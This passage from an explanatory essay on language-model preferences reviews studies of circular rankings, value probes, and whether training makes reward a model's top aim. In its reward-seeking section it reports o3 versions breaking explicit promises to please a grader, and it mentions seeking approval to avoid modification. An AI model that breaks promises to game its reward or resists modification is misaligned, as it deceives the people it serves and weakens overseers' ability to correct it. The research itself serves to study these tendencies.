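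After averaging over severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of the four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can therefore create a consistent ranking as well as circular preferences. Averaging over both orders is justified because it cancels a preference for the first option, but averaging over severity is harder to defend because it combines choices about different acts.

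Wasson and colleagues could not test models whose probabilities aren't available, such as Claude, and they did not let any model reason before answering. Nobody knows whether reasoning would make these rankings more stable.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random noise around a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model instead switches between several rankings, like the academic who met her student in different places. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people a runaway car might hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

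The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices based on any single scale with the same random noise for every option satisfy this condition, but the models violated it in nearly every case. Differences in wording and order did not explain the violations.

This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because their model gives each option its own amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for A and only 0.1 for B and C. B beats C almost every time, but A beats C only about 75% of the time. That breaks the condition, although all three options lie on one scale. A circular preference is harder to explain this way. In one case, the language model gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice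 a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. But the number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where only one ranking is correct, so extra rankings don't necessarily represent different values.

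Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Their test was stricter because a single violation counted as failure. A model with one ranking and uneven errors would also fail it. The two studies also used different models and questions. Together, the studies make a single stable ranking unlikely for many models, but they don't establish what causes the instability.

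### From answers to internals

Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first token, before the model had written anything. The circular preferences they found therefore came from forward passes, which contain no loops. The ten-neuron net showed that choices can be circular without circular wiring, and this is the clearest case of it.

Consistent answers don't reveal a network's internal mechanism either. A chain of vetoes can produce a perfect ranking without comparing any values, as one of the two simulated fly-grooming circuits does. To look for a scale directly, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's value from the network's internal activity. The probes worked better in larger models, and in the largest they were nearly as accurate as a scale fitted to the answers.

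This shows that the network's activity contains information about value, but not that the network uses it to choose. The same problem arose with the rats whose choices didn't change after researchers silenced a region that carries value signals. The probe also receives each outcome by itself, so it can't detect a value that changes with the alternative.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested for means and ends. They described 20 situations, each with two starting states and two final states, and gave the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. In larger models, the value of a starting state was closer to the average value of the final states it could lead to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, which is good evidence that the models valued some states as means. But the experimenters decided in advance which states came last. If the ends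 formed a circle, whichever state they put last would look terminal, like the budget in Kenton and colleagues' test.

### Could training produce one top aim?

Some researchers expect training to make reward a network's single overriding aim. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with an automatic grader scoring each attempt. A habit that helps with one task may be useless for another, but working out what the grader scores highly helps with all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help researchers test such arguments.

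Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing its task.

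| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes had a much larger effect late in training. In control-loop terms, a belief about the grader had come to set the model's reference for how honest to be. This doesn't show that reward is the model's top goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, and that their measure can't distinguish the two. They also note that a model may seek reward in one kind of task but not in another.

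The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is one of several motives that would do equally well in training, so even a model with a single top aim might be aiming for something other than reward.

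Even a model whose only end was reward might not have a simple goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For example, a grader might reward a program for passing its tests, when people care about the tests only because they want the program to work.

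### How to tell a top from a group

Imagine an agent, a language model that works through a long task by itself, writing a program. It has one target for the share of tests the program should pass and another for how much to spend on computing. When money runs short, it settles for fewer passes, and when too many tests fail, it allows itself to spend more. To find out whether one target is on top, an interpretability study would need to take several measurements:

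- **What each target is.** The researchers would have to find the internal activity that represents each target, change it, and check that the agent starts working towards a different level. A probe that only reads the activity can't establish this.
- **Influence in both directions.** They would change the spending target and see whether the target for tests moves, then do the reverse. This has to cover many steps of writing, because a single forward pass has no circle to find.
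- **The route.** They could repeat the experiment while replacing what the agent writes with text from an unaltered run. If the influence disappears, it travelled through the text.
- **Other influences.** They would have to check whether anything else in the agent changes either target.

If each target moves the other, they form a mutually adjusting group. The researchers could then hold one target at several levels and measure the fixed part of the other, as with the pair of loops in the equations. If only the spending target moves the other, it ranks higher, but it is a top only if nothing else moves it. Establishing a group takes only two positive results, so it is easier than establishing a top, which requires a search through every other possible influence. Even a top might not be terminal, so the researchers would also have to apply Kenton and colleagues' test.

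None of the studies described here took all these measurements. Mazeika and colleagues' probes read a value signal without changing it. Højmark and colleagues changed the network's internal belief about the grader and found that this changed its honesty. They did not test whether changing how much the model values honesty would change how much it cares about the grader.
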